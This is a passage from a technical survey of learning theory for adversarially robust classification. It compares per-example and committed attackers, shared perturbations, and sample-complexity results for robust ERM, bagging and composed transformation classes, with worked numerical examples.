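Under the same conditions, Pydi and Jog find that the attacker gains nothing by moving the whole distribution of a class, provided the old points can be paired with new ones so that none moves by more than ε. So a guarantee for the set of such distributions, called the ∞-Wasserstein ball, is equivalent to a per-example guarantee. The equivalence can fail in unusual spaces. Zhang, Yang and Gao construct one in which every harmful move costs more than 101 units, but the cost of moving the whole distribution can be made arbitrarily close to 101. With a limit of 101, the attacker who moves the distribution causes an expected loss of 1, while the per-example attacker causes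 none. This cannot happen when the distance is continuous and the space is complete and separable. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) shows that a single map also attains the worst case for an attacker whose objective includes the squared distance between the original and altered distributions.

### What the attacker loses by not knowing the label

The maps must be allowed to depend on the label, as a simple example shows. Suppose that x is always 0 and that a fair coin decides whether its label is positive or negative. The classifier answers "positive" above 0 and "negative" below, and the attacker can move the input to −1 or to 1. A map of x alone sends 0 to the same place every time, so the classifier always gives the same answer and is wrong half the time. R_com is therefore 1/2, even if 𝒯 contains every such map. An attacker who knows the label can move positive examples to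 −1 and negative ones to 1, so the classifier is always wrong and R_point is 1.

With two classes and the 0-1 loss, we can calculate the cost of not knowing the label exactly. If every replacement in U(x) gets the same answer from the classifier, the label is of no use to the attacker. If U(x) offers both answers, an attacker who knows the label causes an error every time. One who doesn't will aim for the answer that contradicts the likelier label, and fails with probability p(x), the probability of the less likely label given x. The difference between R_point and the best that any map of x alone can achieve is therefore

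E[ p(x), counted only where U(x) offers both answers ]

This is never more than the average of p(x), which is the lowest ordinary risk that any classifier could achieve on the task.

Montasser and colleagues define their framework with maps that cannot use the label, so with two classes, even the risk over all such maps is lower than R_point by exactly the quantity above. The gap is usually much larger for the families they have in mind, such as patches and fixed perturbations, because those maps cannot adapt to x either.

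### A worked example with two overlapping classes

A simple linear classifier lets us calculate all of these risks by hand. It scores each input by its position along the classifier's weight vector and answers "positive" if the score is above 0. The two classes are equally common. Scores of positive examples follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, written N(2, 1), and those of negative examples follow N(−2, 1). The attacker can shift the score by at most r. Changes at right angles to the weight vector do not affect the answer, so we can ignore them. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The figures below are original calculations, not results from the cited papers, and readers can check them with a table of the normal distribution.

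Start with r = 1.

- With no attack, a positive example is misclassified if its score is more than two standard deviations below its mean. By symmetry the same holds for negative examples, so the ordinary risk is Φ(−2) = 2.3%.
- One shift for all inputs helps one class and harms the other. A shift of −1 moves the positive mean to 1 and the negative mean to −3, and the risk is ½[Φ(−1) + Φ(−3)] = ½[15.87% + 0.13%] = 8.0%. Smaller shifts do less harm.
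- An attacker with any map of x alone can choose the answer whenever the score is between −1 and 1. It pushes scores between 0 and 1 below zero and scores between −1 and 0 above it. Errors then come from positive examples with scores between 0 and 1, from negative examples with scores above 1, and from their mirror images. The risk is Φ(−1) − Φ(−2) + Φ(−3) = 13.7%.
- The per-example attacker shifts every positive example down and every negative example up, for a risk of Φ(−1) = 15.9%.

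The last attack uses only two shifts, one per label. For a linear classifier, the worst change to an input depends only on its label, so an attacker with one fixed shift per label already reaches R_point.

| Attacker | Risk for shifts up to r | r = 1 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Φ(−2) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One shift for all inputs | ½[Φ(r − 2) + Φ(−r − 2)] | 8.0% | 49.9% |
| Any map of x alone | Φ(r − 2) − Φ(−2) + Φ(−r − 2) | 13.7% | 97.6% |
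| One shift per label | Φ(r − 2) | 15.9% | 99.9% |
| Per example | Φ(r − 2) | 15.9% | 99.9% |

These numbers agree with the earlier bounds. The per-example attacker needs only the shifts −1 and +1, so k is 2 and R_point can be at most twice 8.00%, or 16.00%. It is 15.87%. The remaining 0.13% comes from examples so far on the wrong side that they fail under both shifts, so the bound counts them twice. Not knowing the label lowers the risk an attacker can cause from 15.9% to 13.7%, a difference of 2.1 percentage points (computed before rounding). This difference is slightly below the ordinary risk of 2.3%, which is the lowest possible for these two classes.

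With r = 5, the committed attacker can cause errors on just under 50% of inputs, however large the shift. A very large shift makes the classifier give every input the same answer, which is right for half of them. The per-example attacker causes errors on almost every input.

Many tiny changes to the features can add up to a large change in the score, so a shift of 5 can be realistic even when the class means are only 4 apart. Tramèr and Boneh analyse a task in which each of n features is weakly related to the label, with a mean of ±α/√n and a standard deviation of 1. Adding the features and dividing by √n gives a score distributed as N(±α, 1), which matches the example above when α = 2. With 10,000 features, changing each one by 0.04, or 4% of its standard deviation, shifts the score by 4. The per-example risk is then 97.7%, while the risk from a single shift applied to all inputs is 48.9%.

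The limit of 50% applies to two balanced classes. With more classes, an attack that makes the network give every input the same label can cause a much higher error rate. Mummadi and colleagues observed that an undefended network with 200 ImageNet classes put almost all images into one wrong class when they added a universal perturbation. If the 200 classes are equally common and every image gets the same label, the error rate is 99.5%. So the gap between the two risks can be small for an undefended network with many classes. Universal perturbations that fool such networks on more than 90% of images support this.

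Mummadi and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the gap that remains in networks that better resist universal perturbations. They compared two perturbations that made a network predict the same false street scene. The perturbation made for a specific image added patterns from the false scene and weakened edges in the real one, such as those of a windowsill. The universal perturbation could only add patterns, because the attacker does not know in advance where the edges will be. They illustrate this with one image and one trained model, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

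### Shared perturbations as a scale between the two risks

An attacker could also choose one perturbation for a small group of inputs. Mummadi and colleagues introduced this case, with the name "heap" for the group, in order to train networks against universal perturbations at a reasonable cost. Let S be the set of allowed perturbations and draw s examples independently from D. The shared-perturbation risk is

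R_s(h) = E[ sup over v in S of (1/s) Σ_i loss(h(x_i + v), y_i) ]

For s = 1 this is R_point. As s grows, one perturbation has to serve more and more inputs, and the attacker comes to resemble a committed one. Mummadi and colleagues state the relationship as a chain in which the group size doubles at each step:

R_point = R_1 ≥ R_2 ≥ R_4 ≥ … ≥ R_com

The proof works with a fixed batch of training examples. If the attacker splits a group of 2s examples into halves and applies the best perturbation for the whole group to both, the total harm is unchanged. Choosing a separate perturbation for each half cannot reduce that harm and may increase it. The argument assumes that each larger group is the union of two groups from the previous step.

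Without that assumption, the chain can fail on a single batch. Suppose four scans in a batch of eight fail only when darkened and the other four fail only when brightened. If each pair contains one scan of each kind, the attacker can spoil one scan per pair, for a risk of 50%. Regrouping the same scans by kind into two groups of four lets the attacker spoil all of them, for a risk of 100%.

The chain does hold for R_s as defined above, because the expectation is over random groups. For any perturbation v, the average loss on a group of t examples equals the average over all its subgroups of size s. Choosing the best v for each subgroup separately gives an average loss at least as high as choosing one v for the whole group. Since each subgroup is a random group of s examples, R_t ≤ R_s whenever s ≤ t, and the sizes need not be powers of two.

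Mummadi and colleagues give no argument for the last link, R_s ≥ R_com, but it is easy to prove. On a random group, a fixed v has an expected average loss of E[loss(h(x + v), y)], and an attacker who sees the group first can do at least as well as by using v. Taking the supremum over v gives R_s ≥ R_com. Again, this holds in expectation but not for every batch, because a batch containing only robust inputs has a shared risk of 0 even if R_com is positive.

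The proof also assumes that the attacker finds nearly optimal perturbations, as Mummadi and colleagues acknowledge. In practice the attacker uses a gradient search, which may miss the best ones, so every measured risk is a lower bound on the true risk. The measured risk for groups of 64 may therefore be lower than R_com, even though the true R_64 is an upper bound on R_com.

How quickly the risk falls along the chain depends on the task. In the example with two normal distributions, restricting the attacker's choices to −1 and +1 changes neither R_point nor R_com.

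| Group size s | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_s | 15.9% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

With groups of 64, the risk is about three quarters of the way from R_point to R_com. It still exceeds R_com because the attacker can exploit random imbalances between the classes in a group. For large groups, this excess halves each time the group size quadruples.

For a finite set of perturbations, R_s always approaches R_com as s grows, by the law of large numbers. It may not for an infinite family 𝒯 of transformations, where T(x) replaces x + v in the definition. Suppose again that x is uniform on [0, 1], and that 𝒯 consists of one transformation for each finite set of points, which causes errors on exactly those points. Each transformation has an error rate of 0, so R_com is 0. But for any group of inputs, some transformation causes errors on all of them, so R_s is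 100% for every s. The attacker has overfitted to the group, and its transformation doesn't work on new inputs. An evaluator who optimises a universal perturbation on a test set and reports the error rate on the same test set has measured a shared risk, which may be well above R_com.

### What an average over inputs hides

For a deterministic classifier and a given transformation, a risk of 1% means that the attack always works on 1% of inputs and never on the others. In the example with 100 inputs, an attacker who wants the classifier to misclassify input 17 can use T_17 and succeed every time, although R_com is only 1%. R_point has the same weakness, since it can be 1% even if attacks succeed on every input from one user in a hundred.

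Neither average gives much protection to small groups. If a group G makes up a share g of all inputs, the overall error rate is at least g times the error rate within the group, so

sup over T in 𝒯 of E[ loss(h(T(x)), y) given x in G ] ≤ R_com(h) / g

An R_com of 1% limits the error rate to 2% in a group that makes up half of the inputs, and to 10% in a group that makes up a tenth. It sets no limit for a group that makes up 1% or less.

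The transformation that does the most harm on average may not do the most harm to a particular group. In the normal example, shifts of −1 and +1 both have an overall risk of 8.0%, but the −1 shift causes errors on 15.9% of positive examples and 0.1% of negative ones, and the +1 shift does the reverse. If only missed positives matter, the committed risk is 15.9%, the same as the per-example risk for positive examples.

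An average over pixels can hide as much as an average over inputs. Mummadi and colleagues cite work by Metzen and colleagues in which a universal perturbation caused a network that labels every pixel of a street scene to miss nearby pedestrians. Pedestrians may cover only a small share of the pixels, so the average could change little even when the network misses them.

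## Learning guarantees when the attacker chooses for each input

Two papers from August and September 2026 established how many examples are needed, in the worst case over distributions, to bring R_point close to the lowest value that any predictor in H achieves. Up to a constant factor, a per-example attacker does not increase this number. But RERM, the formal version of adversarial training, can fail no matter how many examples it gets, and the methods that succeed may have to run RERM a very large number of times.

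### Why low robust error in training can mislead

ERM works for ordinary risk because of uniform convergence. With enough examples, the training error of every predictor in H is close to its true error, so the predictor with the lowest training error also has nearly the lowest true error. The number of examples needed depends on how many patterns of right and wrong answers H can produce on the sample. If H has VC dimension d, Sauer's lemma limits H to at most (em/d)^d patterns on m examples for m ≥ d, which is far below 2^m once m is much larger than d.

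The same limit applies to a fixed attack, in which a map φ replaces every x by φ(x) whatever the classifier, because the m altered inputs are still just m points. In R_point, however, the replacement can differ for each predictor. Whether a predictor fails on an example depends on its predictions across all of U(x), which may be infinite. The robust losses can then produce all 2^m patterns even when d = 1.

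Montasser and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simple construction. It starts with m images whose true label is positive and whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each subset of the images has its own predictor, which answers "positive" everywhere except at one weak spot in the perturbation set of each image in the subset. No two predictors share a weak spot, and no weak spot falls on an original image.

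For every subset of the images, some predictor now fails under attack on exactly that subset, so the robust losses shatter all m images. But the VC dimension of H is only 1. To label two points in all four ways, H would need one predictor that answers "negative" on both points and another that answers "negative" only on the first. Both would have a weak spot at the first point, and the construction doesn't allow two predictors to share a weak spot.

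### A class that no proper learner can learn

Montasser and colleagues turn this into a failure of learning by taking 3m images and keeping only the predictors that are vulnerable on exactly m of them. The data distribution is uniform over 2m of the images, and the learner does not know which 2m. Some predictor in H is vulnerable only on the other m images, so its robust risk is 0 and the problem is realizable.

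Suppose m = 100, so that 200 of the 300 images are in use, and the learner gets 100 training examples. A proper learner must output a predictor with 100 vulnerable images. It does best to choose one whose vulnerable images are all absent from the training sample, which gives a robust training error of 0. But at least half of the images outside the sample are in use, and the learner has no way to identify them. On average, at least 50 of the predictor's 100 vulnerable images will therefore be among the 200 in use, so the average robust risk is at least 25%. The ordinary risk is 0 because every predictor in H classifies every unaltered image correctly.

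For any proper learner, some choice of 2m images makes the expected robust risk at least 1/4, so the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

More examples would solve this problem, since a learner that has seen all 200 images knows which ones to protect. The 2019 paper extends the result to every sample size by combining one copy of the construction for each m into a single class. Each predictor is wrong about the original images of all the other copies, so choosing a predictor from another copy doesn't help the learner. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

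The construction needs very large perturbation sets. Each image must have a separate weak spot for every predictor that is vulnerable there, which for m = 10 means about 10 million weak spots per image. A limit on pixel changes easily allows that many altered images, but a real network's errors need not be arranged this way. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any network architecture in use has the same problem. Something similar does happen in adversarial training, where continued training lowers the robust loss on the training set while robustness on new data gets worse. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe this as robust overfitting. The construction proves that using a proper learner can cause such a gap, but not that it does so in real networks.

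The images also have an easy solution, which is to always answer "positive". That predictor is not in H, but a majority vote over any three different members of H gives the same answers. No two members are wrong at the same point, so at least two of the three are right at every point. Even if each member has a robust risk of 25%, the vote has a robust risk of 0.

### The 2019 learner and its price

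Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of U. Theirs also ends in a majority vote. In the realizable case it works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, proportional to d. This gives a pool of at most order m^d predictors.
2. List every allowed replacement of every training input. The list may be infinite, but replacements with the same label are interchangeable if every predictor in the pool treats them alike, so one of each kind is enough. The dual VC dimension d* limits the number of kinds.
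3. Apply boosting. In each round, pick a predictor from the pool that errs on less than a third of the replacements by weight, then give more weight to the ones it got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are right about every replacement.
4. Keep a random selection of these predictors, with a size proportional to d*, and let them vote. Some selection of this size changes the share of right answers by less than 1/18 at every replacement, so more than half of its members are right everywhere.

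The vote has no robust errors on the training set. As the weak-spot class shows, that alone proves little. The guarantee comes from the fact that a small part of the data determines the vote. There are about d* voters and about d examples behind each, so k examples determine everything, with k of order d·d*. If such a predictor has no robust errors on the whole sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most

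(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k)

The number of examples needed is therefore of order d·d*/ε, times a logarithmic factor. For a class with d = 10 and the largest possible d* of 2,047, d·d* is 20,470, whereas in ordinary learning the corresponding factor is d, or 10. The computation is even less practical, requiring order m^d calls to RERM and order m^(d·d*) time and memory for the boosting. The 2019 paper left open whether the dependence on d could be made linear and suggested bagging as a possible approach.

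### One altered input must fool most of the voters

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging RERMs is enough in the realizable case. Given n examples, the algorithm creates each voter by picking a random t between n/4 and n − 1, drawing t examples with replacement from the first t, and running RERM on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the majority vote of order d* + log(1/δ) voters has robust risk at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

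The proof depends on the position of a supremum. Write f_S for the predictor that RERM returns on a random sample S, and E_S for the average over such samples. The average robust risk of a single RERM is

E[ E_S[ sup over z in U(x) of loss(f_S(z), y) ] ]

Here the attacker can pick a new z for each f_S, and in the class that defeats proper learners this risk need not shrink as the samples grow. Now move the supremum outside the average over voters:

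E[ sup over z in U(x) of E_S[ loss(f_S(z), y) ] ]

The attacker must now use the same z against all the voters, so the expression gives the largest share of them that a single altered input can fool, averaged over inputs. The supremum is still inside the expectation over x, so the guarantee is for R_point.

The same two formulas described a defender who picks a classifier at random, with an attacker who does or does not see the pick. But a majority vote does not depend on hiding anything from the attacker. Even an attacker who knows every voter must find a single z that fools at least half of them, so the R_point of the vote is at most twice the lower expression.

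Montasser shows that this expression is small by turning the attack into a fixed one. For each x, let φ(x) be the replacement that fools the largest share of voters (or comes arbitrarily close to it). The map φ depends on the voters as a group, but not on which sample produced any particular voter. It is therefore the same for all of them, and the limit that d places on error patterns applies again. RERM makes f_S correct on all of U(x) for every x in S, including at φ(x). So f_S is an ordinary predictor with no training errors on the altered data, and classical theory bounds its expected error by order d/n, times a logarithmic factor. A recent bound on the square of the share of fooled voters removes that factor.

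### Why at most 60d left-out examples can fail

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate in September 2026 with a variant they call binomial bagging. Each voter is trained by running RERM on a random subset that includes each training example with probability 1/2. The exact version uses one voter for each of the 2^m subsets.

The proof tests the vote on examples left out of training. Suppose some predictor in H makes no robust errors on m examples. For each i, the RERMs from all subsets of the other examples vote, and the vote fails if it is wrong anywhere in U(x_i). Let q be the number of failures. The claim is that q is at most 60d, however large m is. For each failure, let z_i be one replacement in U(x_i) that the vote gets wrong.

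The first half of the proof shows that many subsets produce predictors with many errors. Half of all 2^m subsets omit example i. If i is a failure, at least half of the predictors from those subsets are wrong at z_i, so at least a quarter of all 2^m predictors are wrong there. The average predictor is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q points. Since no predictor can be wrong on more than q points, at least 1/16 of the predictors must be wrong on q/5 or more. Otherwise, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

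The other half shows that no single pattern with this many errors can be common. The q replacements are fixed points, so for q ≥ d the predictors in H produce at most (eq/d)^d different error patterns on them. By the pigeonhole principle, some pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But a predictor that RERM trained on example i is right on all of U(x_i), including z_i. Any subset whose predictor is wrong at z_i must have omitted example i. All the subsets behind the common pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

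2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only polynomially. With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so 60 failures are impossible. The same calculation rules out 60d failures for larger d.

This proof would not work for a single RERM. Each possible predictor could err at a different point in U(x_i), so there would be no fixed set of points z_i on which to count error patterns.

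A new test example is statistically no different from an example left out of the sample, so the expected robust risk of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. For d = 10, about 12,000 examples bring this bound down to 5%. The proof uses fractions that keep the arithmetic simple, so the true constant is probably smaller than 60. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first t examples, for each t from m/4 to m − 1, and take the majority of these votes.

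### When no predictor is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, an RERM can be wrong even about examples in its own training subset, so the second half of the counting proof no longer holds. A majority vote also discards too much information, because it treats 51% of the votes like 99%. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore use the share of positive votes as a score. They build this score from the first two thirds of the sample, averaging over votes from initial segments of different lengths. They then choose the cut-off that gives the fewest robust errors on the last third.

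The analysis again compares the examples that a subset keeps with those it omits. On the examples it keeps, an RERM makes no more robust errors than any other member of H. Averaged over subsets, that is at most half the number of errors that the best predictor makes on the whole sample. On the omitted examples, the number of errors at the fixed points z_i can be larger, but on average only by order √(dm), because a class of VC dimension d can't follow random choices of examples more closely than that. With some refinement, this leads to the following bound, in which R* is the lowest per-example risk in H and C is a constant:

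R_point(ĥ) ≤ R* + C( √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

The excess over the best predictor shrinks in proportion to 1/m if R* is 0, and eventually in proportion to 1/√m otherwise. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are therefore enough to come within ε of R* for every distribution. No bound that holds for all U can improve these rates by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the special case U(x) = {x} and already needs this many examples in the worst case.

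Montasser covers the agnostic setting with a reduction from the 2019 paper. The reduction uses RERM to find the largest part of the sample on which some predictor makes no robust errors, then boosts bagged predictors on that part. This adds logarithmic factors to the bound. The table omits constants and the dependence on δ.

| Paper | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | RERM calls, realizable |
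|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | d·d*/ε, times a log factor | d·d*/ε², times log factors | m^d |
| Montasser | d/ε | d/ε², times log factors | d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | d/ε | d/ε² | d* + log m for each of about 3m/4 votes |

Both papers are from 2026 and disclose that AI models helped develop the ideas and proofs. The realizable rate is well supported because it has two different proofs, one of them short enough to check by hand. The optimal agnostic rate has only one proof, and its last step builds on a lemma from another paper from August 2026.

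### How many times RERM has to run

Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is infeasible, so a practical version samples voters at random. The share of sampled voters that are wrong must then be close to the share of all voters that are wrong at every possible input simultaneously, because the attacker will look for an input where the two differ. On the order of d* voters are enough, so the dual VC dimension now affects the amount of computation instead of the number of examples. The RERM calls can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting has to wait for the previous one.

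Montasser notes that in ordinary learning, a vote over three ERMs achieves the optimal rate. He proves that under per-example attack, no fixed number of RERM calls is enough for every class. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner limited to d* − 1 RERM calls can fail. For each such learner, there is a robustly realizable distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

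The case d = 1 shows why. Here d* is 3, so the learner has two calls. In Montasser's class, every input that matters has a base label that at most one predictor gets wrong. Suppose the two calls return f_1 and f_2. The inputs include u, which only f_1 gets wrong, and v, which only f_2 gets wrong.

| Input | Base label | f_1 | f_2 | Every other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | positive | negative | positive | positive |
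| v | negative | negative | positive | negative |

f_1 and f_2 each give the same answer on u as on v, so no combination of their answers can separate the two inputs. The robust predictor is very probably among the others, and it gives u and v opposite labels. The attacker can replace a positive example with u and a negative one with v. The training data does not help, because the class contains many copies of these inputs, each in its own random arrangement, and most test examples come from copies that do not appear in it.

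A third predictor breaks the tie, because at most one of any three is wrong at each input, so the majority is right. For general d, up to 2^d − 1 predictors can be wrong at an input, so a majority vote over 2^(d+1) − 1 different predictors is always right. With one fewer predictor, the vote can tie.

The lower bound applies to learners that access H only through RERM calls, and to specially constructed classes. For halfspaces, where d* equals d, the number of calls is moderate, and for feed-forward networks with threshold activations, d* is at most polynomial in d. This is still far from practical for deep learning, because if a network's VC dimension is in the millions, even d* = d would require millions of adversarially trained networks.

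### When one run is enough

A single RERM call is enough whenever the robust losses themselves have a finite VC dimension, although the number of examples then depends on that dimension and not on d. The clearest case is an attacker with at most k replacements for each input, such as a malware author with a fixed list of edits. Between them, m examples have at most km replacements, and H can label these in at most (ekm/d)^d ways. Shattering the m examples would take 2^m patterns, so m can be at most of order d·log k. For d = 10, this count gives a limit of 54 examples when there are three edits and 260 when there are a million. (The composed class H∘𝒯 plays a similar part for committed attackers.)

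Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved, according to Montasser, that one RERM call then succeeds with on the order of d·log(k)/ε examples in the realizable case, up to further logarithmic factors. Bagging removes the log k factor but needs on the order of d* RERM calls. A proper learner can't always avoid the log k factor. In the weak-spot class, the number of replacements needed to defeat a sample grows exponentially with the sample's size, so the number of examples that can be insufficient grows in proportion to log k.

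Some classes allow proper learning even when U(x) is infinite. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number, which is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of predictors from H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a 1/k fraction of them dissent. If this number is finite, a proper learner can replace the vote with that member of H. The learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples, though it still runs RERM many times. For cut-off rules on scans, k is 2, because a vote over cut-offs is itself a cut-off. The weak-spot class has no finite projection number.

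A weaker benchmark can also make learning easier. In learning with tolerance, the attacker can move inputs by at most r, but the learner only has to match the error that the best predictor in H would have if the attacker could move inputs slightly farther, such as 1.1r. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues showed that a variant of RERM works in this setting under certain geometric conditions. Even with tolerance, proper learning is impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1.

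### Assumptions behind the guarantees

All these theorems assume that RERM is solved exactly. The counting proof needs this to infer that a predictor trained on example i is correct on all of U(x_i). Adversarial training of a deep network ensures correctness at best on the replacements that its search finds. If networks trained on different subsets share undiscovered weak spots, a vote over the networks has them too. Hanneke and Shaeiri list it as an open question whether bagging such approximate RERMs would improve robustness on new data or reduce robust overfitting.

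The learner must also know U, since RERM searches it during training. Montasser cites earlier work on learners that do not know U but can ask a perfect attacker for a successful replacement whenever one exists. His result reduces the number of these requests from exponential to polynomial in d and d*. His bound still includes a factor called the Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard a class is to learn one example at a time and is infinite even for cut-off rules on a line.

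The claim that robust learning needs no extra examples is about worst-case distributions, and for a particular distribution it can need many more. Schmidt and colleagues found in 2018 that two overlapping Gaussian classes in n dimensions take a constant number of examples to learn without an attacker, but at least order √n/log n with one. This is compatible with the claim because linear classifiers in n dimensions have a VC dimension of n + 1, so some other distribution requires order n examples even without an attacker. A particular U can also make learning easier. If H contains every possible function and the attacker can replace any input with any other, only the two constant functions are worth considering. In the realizable case, a single example then shows which one is right, even though d is infinite.

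Finally, the guarantee is relative to the best predictor in H. No cut-off rule has a per-example risk below 1/3 on the three scans, so with that class more training data would only bring a learner closer to 1/3. A lower risk would require a richer class, or a smaller U if the real attacker can do less than U allows.

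## Learning guarantees when the attacker commits in advance

A per-example attacker can defeat RERM because each predictor can fail at different altered inputs, so the robust losses can form any pattern on the training sample. A committed attacker applies one transformation to the whole sample, so most of ordinary learning theory applies again. A proper learner succeeds whenever the composed class H∘𝒯 has a finite VC dimension, written vc(H∘𝒯). The guarantee can still be weak, because vc(H∘𝒯) may be much larger than d, and the risk the learner has to match, OPT∞, may be high.

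### Each transformed predictor is an ordinary classifier

Applying T and then h gives a function h∘T from inputs to labels, which is also a classifier. The error rate of h under the attack T equals the ordinary risk of h∘T on clean data, so R_com(h) is the highest ordinary risk among the classifiers h∘T for T in 𝒯.

In their 2024 paper on transformations, Montasser and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case training error:

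ĥ = argmin over h in H of max over T in 𝒯 of (1/m) Σ_i loss(h(T(x_i)), y_i)

They prove that on the order of (vc(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to ensure that R_com(ĥ) ≤ OPT∞ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, h* is a predictor in H whose committed risk is OPT∞, or as close to it as we like.

1. By uniform convergence over H∘𝒯, the training error of every h∘T is within ε/2 of its true error, for all h and T at once.
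2. The committed risk of ĥ is therefore at most its worst-case training error plus ε/2.
3. The worst-case training error of ĥ is at most that of h*, because the learner chose the lowest.
4. The worst-case training error of h* is at most OPT∞ + ε/2, again by step 1. Adding the two halves gives OPT∞ + ε.

The attacker may choose T after seeing ĥ, and the proof still holds because step 1 covers every pair of h and T. If OPT∞ is 0, the number of examples needed falls to order (vc(H∘𝒯)·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

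The dimension of H∘𝒯 also limits how far an attacker can overfit. In the earlier example with one transformation for every finite set of points, for any given sample, some transformation caused an error on every example, although each transformation had a true error rate of 0. That family makes vc(H∘𝒯) infinite. With a finite dimension and enough examples, the transformation that does the most harm on the sample does nearly as much on new inputs.

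### How large the composed class can be

The table gives bounds on vc(H∘𝒯) from the 2024 paper, up to constant factors except in the linear case.

| Transformations | Bound on vc(H∘𝒯) |
|---|---|
| Finite family | d + log(size of 𝒯) |
| Linear maps, any number | d, if the first layer of H can be any matrix |
| ReLU networks | (total depth) × (total parameters) × log(total parameters) |
| Maps from n bits to n bits | log n × (d + sum of the VC dimensions of the n output bits) |

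For a finite family, the bound comes from counting label patterns. Each T turns m inputs into m altered inputs, which H can label in at most (em/d)^d ways when m ≥ d. All the transformations together give at most |𝒯|·(em/d)^d patterns, and shattering m inputs requires 2^m. With d = 10, m can be at most 33 for three transformations and 60 for a million. The limits for a per-example attacker with the same numbers of edits were 54 and 260. They are higher because that attacker can use a different edit on each example. This puts the number of edits inside the power, so the bound multiplies d by the logarithm of that number instead of adding the logarithm to d. Counting gives a rather loose bound, since it allows 30 inputs for a single transformation, where the true dimension is at most 10.

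If both the predictors and the transformations are feed-forward networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero), then h∘T is a deeper network of the same kind. The bound in the table comes from *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett and colleagues, 2017), which proves that the dimension of such networks is at most of order WL·log W for W parameters and L layers, and can be as large as order WL·log(W/L). If a classifier has 10 layers and a million parameters, and the attacker's network has 5 layers and 100,000 parameters, combining them raises WL from 10 million to 16.5 million, which increases the bound by about two thirds. But for ε = 0.1, a dimension of 16.5 million gives a bound of 1.65 billion examples before constants and the log factor, so the bound is more useful for comparing families than for deciding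 how much data to collect.

A very expressive family of maps 𝒯 can represent almost any change in the inputs. Montasser and colleagues cite a theorem by Brenier that, under mild assumptions, for any two distributions on Euclidean space there is a map that turns one into the other. However, if 𝒯 contained all maps and at least one predictor in H gave both answers, H∘𝒯 could label any set of points in every possible way, and the learning theorem would guarantee nothing.

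For inputs made of n bits, the bound treats each output bit of T as a separate yes-or-no function of the input and adds up the dimensions of these functions. It is tighter than the bound from counting transformations when the family is large. If every output bit can be any linear threshold function of the input bits, the bound is of order n²·log n for small d, while the logarithm of the number of transformations is of order n³. For permutations of the bits, counting gives the tighter bound. With 18 bits there are 18! permutations, and log₂(18!) is about 53, while the dimensions of the output bits already add up to 72. The bound does not cover a model that trains on short inputs and then handles longer ones, because these maps keep the number of bits the same.

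### Shifts and convolutions in the linear bound

The linear bound is the most surprising of the four, because the attacker adds nothing to the dimension even when 𝒯 is infinite. If a predictor h multiplies the input by a matrix W and then applies some function f, its output on the altered input is f(W(Tx)) = f((WT)x). WT is another matrix, so h∘T already belongs to H.

A universal perturbation x + v is not a linear map, because it sends zero to v and a linear map must send zero to zero. Montasser and colleagues list fixed noise among their linear examples and say that linear transformations can represent adversarial patches. A patch also adds a constant, because it replaces some pixels with fixed values. A small change corrects the argument. As noted earlier, the adjustable constants in a network's first layer can absorb a shift, because W(x + v) + b = Wx + (Wv + b). The corrected argument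 covers patches at fixed positions and the dots on a camera lens, which blend a fixed colour into each pixel.

Without an adjustable constant, the bound can fail. For example, the rules "positive if wx > 0" on a line have a VC dimension of 1. Adding shifts turns them into cut-offs at any point and in either direction, which have dimension 2. For linear classifiers in n dimensions, the VC dimension also rises by only 1, from n to n + 1. Software that adds a perturbation to an image usually also clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 255, which is not a linear operation. ReLU units can compute clipping, so the network bound applies instead.

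A constrained first layer is a more serious problem. Montasser and colleagues say the result includes convolutional networks, whose first layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image. But if W is a convolution, WT usually isn't one. A minimal convolutional network might multiply every pixel by the same weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a cut-off. It responds only to total brightness, so its VC dimension is 2. Suppose 𝒯 contains every mask that blacks out some pixels and keeps the rest. Take n images, where n is the number of pixels, each with a different single bright pixel. For any subset of these images, the mask that keeps only their bright pixels makes the network answer "positive" on exactly that subset. All n images are therefore shattered, and the dimension rises from 2 to at least n. The same objection applies to image transformers, which multiply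 every patch by the same matrix.

The finite bound still holds for these networks. A list of 1,000 masks adds only about log₂(1,000), or 10, to the dimension, up to constants. For a convolutional network, listing the transformations is therefore safer than relying on their linearity.

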